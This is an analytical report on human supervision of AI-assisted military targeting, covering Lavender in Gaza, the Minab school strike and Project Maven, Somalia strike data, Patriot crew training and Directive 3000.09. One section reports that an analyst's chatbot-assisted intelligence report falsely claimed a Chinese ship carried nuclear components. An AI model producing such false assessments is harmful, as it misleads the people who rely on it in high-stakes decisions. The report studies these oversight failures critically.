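Early reviews go out of date. A former official quoted in AlterNet's *Officials say Trump relied on false intel to spin school bombing* said that a site in the database may go unreviewed until a strike on it is considered. If a thousand sites come up for consideration in the same week, the short times in the table start to matter. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets in Iran may not have received updated checks. Planners had also added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the war.

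### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described an AI system called Lavender that the army had used early in the Gaza war. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak had marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and human reviewers often served as a "rubber stamp" for its output. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

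The army denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Part of the disagreement is about words, since a database that combines information about people can also rank them. But the army and the officers contradict each other about how carefully people checked the targets, and no public records settle the question.

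If the officers' account is right, the check was close to useless for catching the most important error, that Lavender might mistake a civilian man for a militant. Confirming that the target was a man would not reveal this. If the 10% rate held throughout, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

A staff shortage does not explain the 20-second checks very well either. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about five working weeks. A hundred analysts could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in less than two weeks. Finding trained people in the middle of a war would have been difficult, and the list kept changing, but the army could have made the checks longer by accepting fewer strikes per day.

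The officers also told the magazine that commanders had permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The army disputed this too. Civilian deaths within that limit would not be errors by the reviewer or Lavender, because the policy allowed them.

These accounts contrast with the experiments in which Israeli military personnel were warier of an AI system than of human intelligence officers. Both could be accurate. The volunteers in the experiments could reject a strike without consequences for themselves, while officers in Gaza worked under orders and under pressure to produce targets. If that explains the difference, the officers' approvals may reflect their commanders' wishes more than their own trust in the machine.

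### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182. Most of the dead were children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

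The United States has said very little officially. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, and Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released findings. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

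Some of the review's findings have leaked. In September, officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that it had found outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The headline overstates the evidence in the article, which lists AI as one of several causes.

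**Outdated intelligence.** The military's database still listed the site as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

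Old pictures may not fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Unless the military's own pictures were much worse, someone could have recognised a school in them. Perhaps nobody looked closely at a site that the file described as a naval base.

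**Staff cuts.** *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The first two cases in the time budget use these team sizes, although the team's job was never to check every target. According to Erfan's summary, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials who thought the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties in general, but nobody can say whether it would have flagged the Minab site.

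The military was also already short of people to do targeting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

**Reliance on AI.** Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. This looks like automation bias, specifically an error of omission. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If Palantir understood this division of labour but the software's users did not, each side may have assumed that the other was checking.

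In another leak, three sources told CNN that alerts in the military's target-development platform had flagged intelligence on potential Iranian targets as needing re-verification, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The accounts do not say whether this platform was part of Maven. If the accounts are right, the commanders overrode a correct warning because they wanted targets quickly, which is a different mistake from trusting a machine too much.

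The secrecy has made the causes harder to learn from. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that CENTCOM received the investigation's findings in April, but only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews. By early July the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Officers still choosing targets in Iran could have used the information in the meantime. The military has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

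### Did Maven cause the Minab strike?

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and cannot correct the official databases. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause and ordinary human error was more probable.

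These statements can be reconciled. If the database listed the school as a naval facility, Maven could have recommended it without adding an error, and a commander could still have made the final decision. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further, arguing that AI would probably not have made this error. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and software can search far more such material than an analyst can. The military also had computer vision that could compare old and new satellite pictures. But by Albergotti's own account, reviewers would normally request the comparison only after noticing something odd, so the tool was least likely to help with sites that looked routine.

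Three questions about Maven remain open:

- Did it add the site to the list for the first day, or raise its priority?
- Did anyone skip a check because they thought Maven had done it?
- Would commanders have attempted 1,000 targets in a day without it?

The last may matter most. A wrong entry had sat in the database for years without hurting anyone. It became dangerous when the military used a large part of the list at once, which faster software made easier. Still, the United States has bombed from bad records without this kind of AI. In 1999 American aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts got a military office's location wrong and the databases meant to protect embassies listed an old address. As I read the accounts, they don't rule Maven out, but the outdated record is the best-supported cause, and the software probably contributed through speed and misplaced confidence.

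### The Chinese ship's cargo

An error can also enter before anyone proposes a target. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces in the Middle East had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel earlier that year, during the Iran war. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) states that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that an analyst had prepared the intelligence report with AI's help. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo.

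The report was "entirely false" and nearly caused a confrontation. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned boarding, when military planes were already in the air. One source thought the incident had "almost started a war", which is an opinion about how China would have responded. Even without a war, boarding another nuclear power's ship on false grounds would have been serious.

Keating notes that CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, misread a genuine document, or given a cautious answer that the analyst then overstated. Each would need a different remedy. Keating's view that the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias assumes that the analyst had contrary evidence and neglected it, which nobody has established.

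Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from. This would make the error harder for the next reader to catch, because a false claim in fluent prose looks much like a true one.

Human supervision failed at first, then worked when someone caught the error, though it is unclear whether it worked by design. A required second check that came late would offer some reassurance about the system, but a remark from someone who happened to know about the cargo would not.

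### Maven in Somalia

The cases so far are single incidents and one disputed account of a whole campaign. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), published in November by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, tries to look at a longer run of strikes. It compares civilian harm from American operations in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's algorithms arrived at an airbase used by American special forces. Civilian harm rose, and the study finds no evidence that Maven reduced it.

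The main difficulty is that Maven was not the only change. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which freed commanders from an earlier rule requiring near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. The two changes give three periods:

| Period | Looser strike rules | Maven in Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2017 | No | No |
| April to November 2017 | Yes | No |
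| From December 2017 | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the periods before and after December 2017 mixes the effects of the rules and the software. Comparing only the second and third periods is fairer, since the looser rules applied in both. But the second period lasted eight months and included at most a few dozen strikes, so one bad attack could change the result. Commanders may also have taken time to use their new freedom, in which case part of the rules' effect would appear only after Maven arrived.

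The number of strikes also affects total civilian deaths. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. If the average strike had killed as many civilians in both years, total deaths would still have risen by 80%. A rise in deaths per strike would be more informative, though the looser rules could also cause that by allowing riskier attacks.

Looser rules could therefore explain the rise, and the timing doesn't rule them out. They also make it hard to tell whether Maven made strikes safer, because it might have prevented some deaths while the rules caused more. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so outsiders can't compare assisted and unassisted strikes under the same rules. The study gives good reason to doubt confident claims that Maven protected civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused civilian deaths.

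Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria where Maven's part is clearer. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, its software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

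According to that account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. People then decided it was a threat, at night and in the middle of a raid. A detector that finds more vehicles gives a commander more of these decisions to make, but it does not show who is inside the vehicles.

### Which failures were failures of supervision?

Here, a failure of supervision means that people had a machine's incorrect output in front of them and a fair chance to discover the error, but missed it. Several of the failures above do not fit that definition.

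| Failure | Main kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officers checked Lavender's targets for about 20 seconds | Supervision, probably because of command policy | Anonymous officers; the army denies it |
| Commanders accepted a known error rate and many civilian deaths | Command policy | Anonymous officers; the army disputes it |
| The note about Minab never reached the target database | Data | Leaks, supported by public satellite images |
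| CENTCOM cut its civilian-harm team | Staffing | Press reports citing officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Command policy | Three anonymous sources |
| CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Supervision | Leaked findings of the unpublished review |
| An analyst passed on a false report about a ship's cargo | Supervision | Four anonymous sources |
| Civilian harm rose in Somalia | Unknown | A before-and-after comparison |

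The case of the Chinese ship is the most straightforward failure of supervision, but it also has the fewest known details. At Minab, the first failure was in the data. Public evidence of the school was easy to find, so better supervision could still have saved it, but only if commanders had given someone the time and responsibility to look.

An unlinked database and a missing reviewer are organisational failures that belong to the usability gap. A commander's decision to accept more civilian deaths falls outside it, because expert users would carry out the same policy with the same result, perhaps more efficiently.

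In all of these cases, the number of proposals that people rejected is missing. If reviewers in the Iran war rejected one in ten of Maven's suggestions, and mostly the right ones, Minab was a terrible exception in a system that otherwise worked. If they rejected almost none, their approval was a formality. CENTCOM presumably has records that could show which is closer to the truth, but it has not released them.

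## Does training make people better supervisors of automated weapons?

Training can make people less likely to follow a machine's wrong advice. The best experiment found no similar improvement in noticing problems that the machine failed to flag. The evidence for real air-defence crews is weaker, because it comes mostly from tests without a comparison group and from soldiers' opinions of their own skill.

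### Three remedies tested in the laboratory

In the 1999 flying experiment, students often followed a computer aid even when it contradicted gauges they knew were always right. Skitka's *Automation* describes a further experiment designed to prevent this. It used the same task with 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. The aid gave each crew six wrong instructions and did not alert them to six events that needed a response.

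The crews received one of three kinds of training:

| What the students heard beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, because people rely on such aids too much and make two kinds of error, which the trainer explained | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors to students reduced them by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Merely ordering students to check made no significant difference. But even the students who heard the explanation followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

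None of the training changed how often students missed events that the aid failed to report. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unreported events. Skitka also tried adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions and giving the pilot a second crew member, but neither change significantly reduced either kind of error.

The difference is probably because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to check, while nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event. The trainer's explanation included advice to keep watching the gauges anyway, but this did not help.

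The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since only 32 crews received each kind of training. The result for pairs may also depend on how Skitka divided the work. The second student had to solve 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, and someone who only watched the gauges might have caught more. All the students flew soon after their training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit of the explanation lasts.

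Another remedy is to let people see the machine fail while they are learning to use it. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tried this with 24 volunteers, who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnosis, though still not all of it. The experiment was too small to show whether the extra checking would prevent many wrong decisions.

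A third idea is to make people accountable, so that they expect to explain their performance to someone else. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that accountability reduces many judgement biases other than automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students also showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

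Imposing accountability worked less well on professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that it made no significant difference to airline-type pilots in a flight simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

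The pilots are probably the better guide to weapon crews, because crews already know that they may face an inquiry if they shoot down the wrong aircraft. Adding another threat of blame may not change much. Explaining how automation misleads people looks more promising and costs almost nothing, but it is unlikely to remove most of the errors.

### A simulator exercise for fire control officers

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US Army created a three-week course for *air defence artillery fire control officers*. These officers authorise Patriot units to fire, and they sit with an Air Force crew that tracks and directs friendly aircraft. If a Patriot system misidentifies an aircraft as a missile, the officer can ask the crew whether the aircraft is friendly.

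In *Evaluating Simulated Military Training Exercises*, Boese (2013) used recordings from two courses in 2012 to measure how long students took to order Patriot to engage three ambiguous threats. Each course had two weeks of classes and a week in a simulator, where each student did a practice run and, a day or two later, a graded run that decided whether they qualified.

In the August practice runs, after two weeks of classes, students let through about 47% of the threats that Boese assessed, and nearly every student failed to stop at least one. They were much faster in the graded runs, by an average of just over three minutes for the first threat, and the improvement was statistically significant for all three threats.

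Boese concluded that the classes had done little to build operational skill and that students had gained most of it from the practice run. The first conclusion is slightly too strong, because nobody tested the students before the classes and they might have done even worse without them. But the classes clearly did not prepare most students to pass.

The improvement after practice is harder to interpret, because the graded run repeated the practice scenario. An officer could do better by remembering when the missiles would come. Boese recognised this problem, which a new scenario of equal difficulty would have solved. Nobody retested the officers months later to see what they had retained, although Boese suggested it.

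The measurements also leave out the mistake that led the Army to create the course, which was shooting down friendly aircraft that Patriot had misclassified. Students passed by ordering strikes against every incoming enemy missile, and Boese timed how quickly they did so. Boese argued that quicker officers have more time to investigate doubtful tracks. That is true if they identify targets faster, but officers can also be quick because they don't investigate. A student who ordered Patriot to engage everything immediately would have scored very well on both measures, while shooting down any misclassified friendly aircraft.

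Qualification could mean even less than that. All 13 students in the January course passed, but the instructors had not given everyone the same test. One student did not have to respond to any of the three ambiguous threats.

Simulators can still supply experience that war rarely does. Each student directed about 20 strikes in roughly an hour and a half, while all the US Army's Patriot units together made 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion. Hosting the exercise cost about $40,000 in contractor support. Boese proposed comparing courses with one or two weeks of classes and one or two weeks in the simulator. The Army could afford the comparison at that price, and it could add friendly aircraft that look like missiles and count how many the students shot at.

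### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The Army Research Institute, which studies soldiers' behaviour and training, tried to train judgement more directly. It worked with the defence company Northrop Grumman to develop the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a set of computer lessons for new crew members. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, describe how they built and tested it.

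The lessons present an imaginary air battle but don't imitate Patriot's controls. They stop at points where an expert would have to think, for example when several aircraft attack at once, or when equipment breaks down and the crew must decide whether to repair it or keep fighting. The soldier chooses or ranks possible responses and picks the facts that matter. The program then compares the answers with those of a panel of Patriot experts and explains the experts' reasoning. Later lessons are harder and give less help.

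Twenty soldiers from an air-defence brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tried the lessons in a single session, spending an average of two hours and 13 minutes on them. Thirteen were tactical control assistants, who help with firing decisions, and four were warrant officers. None was a commissioned officer, although commissioned officers usually make those decisions.

The soldiers' average scores fell from 76% in the beginners' lesson to 64% in the intermediate one and to between 42% and 53% in the three advanced ones. This drop shows that the lessons got harder, but it doesn't measure learning, because the soldiers never took the same test, or an equally hard one, before and after training.

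The evidence of improvement comes from the soldiers' ratings of themselves. They rated their skill in 11 areas on a scale from 0 to 7, giving both the "before" and "after" ratings after the training. The ratings rose in every area, and the rise was statistically significant in six, all of which concerned priorities or anticipating events such as a missile launch. The average for setting work priorities, for example, rose from 3.94 to 4.89.

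Dealing with tracks that Patriot had misclassified was not among the six. Its average rating rose from 3.72 to 4.33, an increase just short of statistical significance. A convincing result would have mattered most for this skill, which might have saved the Tornado in 2003.

Even the significant ratings are weak evidence. People who have just spent two hours on a course have an obvious reason to say it helped, and the study had no comparison group of soldiers who spent the time on something else. Graves and colleagues admit they cannot say whether the soldiers made better decisions afterwards. They did not test whether the benefit lasted or carried over to a crew working at a real Patriot console.

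The experts' answers are also an uncertain standard. The experts disagreed before reaching a consensus, and some soldiers disputed their reasoning or said that their own unit's procedures required something different. These disagreements may help training, since arguing about a hard case is a good way to learn from it, but they make the scores harder to use as a measure of who would supervise Patriot well.

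The trainer is therefore a reasonable idea that still needs a proper trial. Half of a brigade's new crews could use it for several weeks while the other half did their usual training. Examiners who did not know which crews had used it could then test all of them in a simulator, with misclassified aircraft that none of the crews had seen before.

### What Patriot crews thought they needed

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators what makes supervision go wrong. The interviewees put eight problems in order of the harm that each could do to a mission. A score of 8 marks the most harmful:

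| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine important information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixating on one piece of information | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Trouble identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's advice uncritically | 3.0 |
| Managing settings and firing at the same time | 2.8 |

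Uncritical trust ranked second from last, although the Army's inquiries had blamed it for the shootdowns. Crews may have become more sceptical since 2003. They may also be poor judges of this problem, because people who trust a machine too much rarely notice it. Warrant officers, Patriot's technical specialists, worried about uncritical trust more than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suspected that knowing the system better makes its errors easier to imagine, but their groups were too small to test this.

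The top answer fits that suspicion and suggests that a lesson on automation bias needs to be taught alongside a good technical course. Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training but did not report testing whether any of them improved performance.

### Patriot training after 2003

After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted crews to train on confusing situations with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explained that crews would first need routine expertise, which lets them work quickly and correctly when the system behaves as it should. They would then also need adaptive expertise, the ability to deal with situations that no drill covers.

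Repeating the 2003 shootdowns in a simulator would not be enough to build adaptive expertise. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, point out that future surprises will be different, so crews who have memorised the old ones may be no better prepared. Crews also have to avoid overcorrecting and distrusting everything the system tells them. After more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes, the Navy had similarly found that better displays could not make up for weak expertise, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals.

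Hawley reported in 2017 that Army instructors had added incidents like those of 2003 to their training and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. The Army also officially accepted that the system could be wrong, and put more people in a position to check a decision to fire.

Before trying the cognitive skills trainer, 14 of 20 soldiers said that their training often or always required them to analyse information to counter wrong classifications. Their answers suggest that the unit practised more than the correct sequence of button presses, but all 20 came from one brigade and nobody observed the training they described.

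Between late 2005 and mid-2006, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software that the Army had written partly to correct the faults exposed in 2003. The unit completed its training events, and a record that listed only those events would have shown steady progress, but its soldiers and crews did not reach their performance objectives.

Seven years later, DOT&E's *Patriot*, a 2013 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, found that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". The office had found the same in tests of two earlier versions of the software. By 2013 the Army had dealt with 14 of the office's 21 outstanding recommendations, but "Improve Patriot training" was one of the seven still open.

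The crews in the 2013 test probably performed somewhat worse than an average Army crew would have, because the Army had moved many of the unit's experienced operators to other units that were about to deploy before the test began. The public assessment doesn't include a score for the operators, so how far they fell short is unknown. The transfers can't be the whole explanation, though, since the office also called the training inadequate, as it had twice before.

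In 2017 Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. The main reasons, he said, were that the Army had added new material to old courses without making them much longer and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

Other figures fit Hawley's point about turnover. Eleven of the 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg had been in their current job for six months or less. The 15 operators whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, while the eight trainers averaged 13. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) reviewed nine years of research on Patriot and grouped the findings under weak expertise, fading skills and poor coordination within crews. Frequent transfers would make all of these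 worse, because a crew that keeps losing members has to keep relearning how to work together.

This record shows that adding the right topics to a course was not enough to produce good supervisors. It doesn't show that training fails to produce them, because the Army never tried the remedy that Hawley recommended. The Army changed what it taught much more than how long it taught it or how long people stayed. Hawley also doubts that more simulator time would solve everything, because the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene are the hardest to reproduce.

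### How to judge a course for AI or drone operators

The Patriot experience suggests how to read an army's claims about training people to use AI targeting software or semi-autonomous drones. Some of the figures that it might publish have little to do with supervision:

| Possible claim | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| 5,000 people completed the course | The army delivered the training |
| 95% passed | Most people met the standard, which may not include catching the machine's errors |
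| Graduates feel better prepared | Their confidence rose |
| Graduates catch more of the machine's errors than similar people who did not take the course, and reject no more of its correct decisions | They supervise better on the day of the test |
| They still do so six months later, with unfamiliar errors | The skill lasts and applies to new situations |

The Patriot trainer reached the third row. Boese's exercise did test performance, but it measured speed and missed threats. Skitka's experiment, which used students and a simple task, reached part of the fourth row.

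Results from drone courses are especially easy to misread because the courses teach both flying and supervision. An operator may steer a drone through a window on the first attempt and still fail to notice that its tracking software has switched from a tank to a passing lorry. A pass rate based on flying would not measure supervision. To test that, an examiner would have to make the tracker go wrong during the test, preferably without warning.

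A short final exercise probably contains too few system errors to test supervision properly. Suppose trained operators catch 60% of a system's errors and untrained ones catch 40%. If each group faces only 20 errors, the uncertainty in the difference (one standard error) is about 15 percentage points, so a 20-point gap could easily be luck. With 100 errors each, the uncertainty falls to about 7 points, and the same gap is fairly convincing. The errors also need to be spread over many operators, or one unusually good or bad operator could decide the result.

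Even a good course loses its value if its graduates leave. If an army trains 1,000 operators and moves a quarter of those remaining to other work each year, about 560 are left after two years, and some of them will have had little practice. The number still in the job who have recently passed a test would be more informative than the number ever trained.

Training also has limits. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, argues that weaknesses such as opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for overseeing a weapon are largely fixed by the time it enters service. Skitka's students are a partial counterexample, since an explanation cut one kind of error by a third without any change to the display. But those students had gauges that were always right, unlike an operator who sees only the software's own summary.

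## What do doctrine and policy require of the human operator?

Patriot training changed slowly even though the Army's own inquiries had called for better training. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required adequate training for everyone who operates an automated weapon, but this requirement passes through several other documents before it affects what a crew does.

*Policy* sets out what a force may do, *doctrine* describes how it should fight, and *unit procedures* tell a crew which buttons to press and whom to call. All three played a part when Patriot shot down the F-18 in 2003. Policy allowed units to fire at ballistic missiles, Army doctrine relied on automatic mode to fight them, and a new unit procedure kept the launchers on standby. The officer who readied the launchers does not seem to have broken any rule. The danger came from combining automatic mode with the standby procedure.

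### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version had the same wording, which CNAS (2023) describes as central to the American position in UN talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version missed a chance to clear up the old one's ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association noted that it still did not explain what "appropriate levels" meant.

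The vagueness is partly deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It also distinguished judgment about the use of force from manual control of the weapon.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Suppose a commander checks that a stretch of sea is free of civilian ships, then sends an armed drone there for two hours to attack any missile boat of a certain class. The drone finds such a boat and sinks it without further approval. The commander has exercised judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, and the policy could allow this if senior officials had approved the weapon. But that judgment would not protect a fishing boat that entered the area an hour later if the drone's software misclassified it as a missile boat.

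Even a semi-autonomous weapon can fire several times on one approval. Its operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, instead of each aircraft in it. A general type of aircraft does not count as a group. If an operator approves an attack on a group of four aircraft and one of them is friendly, there may be no later decision point at which to notice the mistake.

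The central sentence also concerns design more than behaviour. A weapon can allow its operator to exercise judgment while the operator approves everything. Other parts of the directive try to prevent this:

| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The services certify that operators have had training in using judgment, and review that training periodically | How long it lasts, what the pass mark is and when operators requalify |
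| Interface | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status, and tell which actions are theirs and which are the machine's | How quickly, and with how many targets at once |
| Testing | Testers use realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour | The acceptable rate of wrong attacks |
| Software changes | The services check that updates have not weakened critical safety features | How much retesting each change needs |
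| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the time and area its users intended, or else stops or asks for more instructions | How wide those limits may be |

The interface rules are good, and a Patriot console that met them might have prevented the F-18 shootdown. Together, the training, interface and testing rules come close to requiring human systems integration.

The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it gives no number. That is defensible because it covers everything from ships' guns to drones. A minimum review time of ten minutes would make sense before a strike on a building, but not when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship. Numbers belong in the doctrine and procedures for each weapon. Many of those are not public, so crews may have numerical limits even though the directive gives none.

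### Which weapons get a senior review?

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow proper human judgment. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring proof that people can supervise the weapon.

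Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that target only objects, not people, to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks. These exemptions appear to cover the kinds of weapon involved in all four Aegis and Patriot shootdowns. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on training, interfaces and testing, but the three officials do not have to verify that they comply.

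The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The duty to train operators still applies, but urgent programmes are the most likely to neglect it, as happened with the Husky bomb detector and the mine-resistant trucks.

The policy does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so its training rules probably did not cover the staff who used decision-support software to review targets before Minab.

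### Positive human control

Army air defence used a similar phrase long before the directive. Crews were supposed to keep "positive human control" of engagements, but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term.

Whether the missile crew in the F-18 shootdown had positive control depends on how the term is defined. They had it if it means that a person could have stopped the missile, because an operator could have aborted it in flight. They also had it if it means that a human order had to come before the launch. But they did not have it if it means that someone knowingly decided to fire.

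The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is nearly as vague as the older "positive human control." The directive improves on the older phrase by adding specific duties, such as showing operators what the machine is about to do. An inspector could check whether a display does that, but would have to define positive human control before checking a crew for it.

### British, NATO and Chinese policy

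Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence allows people to exercise this involvement by setting limits beforehand. It gives the example of a ship whose defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person could react.

The ministry followed this in 2024 with *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), which turns the principles into duties for people who build and run AI projects. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams assess ethical risks and plan how people will work with the system. This makes it easier to find out who should have acted. Like the American directive, JSP 936 requires trained users, but it sets no common minimum review time, workload limit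 or pass mark for catching the machine's errors.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for ways to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Member states have to write their own rules to apply it. The principles contain nothing measurable, but NATO's review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard in 2023, and a certificate could eventually require a test of operators as well as software. NATO researchers have also studied how to design systems for meaningful human control.

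China has proposed a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks lists five basic characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a stop button would make it acceptable, even if the operator had no training and only two seconds to use it. The paper sets no standard for the operator's time, information, workload, qualification or power to refuse.

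The four approaches differ in tone more than in precision. None would tell an inspector how many targets a tired analyst may approve in an hour. The next table sets the American directive, the most detailed of the four on weapons, beside some invented rules for people who review planned targets:

| | Directive 3000.09 | A rule that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | At least ten minutes for each target |
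| Information | The system's status, and which tasks belong to whom | The date of every picture and record behind the target |
| Workload | No limit | At most 40 targets in an eight-hour shift |
| Qualification | Certified training, with no pass mark | Caught 80% of planted errors in a test within the past six months |
| Authority to refuse | A way to deactivate the weapon's functions | Any reviewer can hold a target, and only a named officer can release it, in writing |

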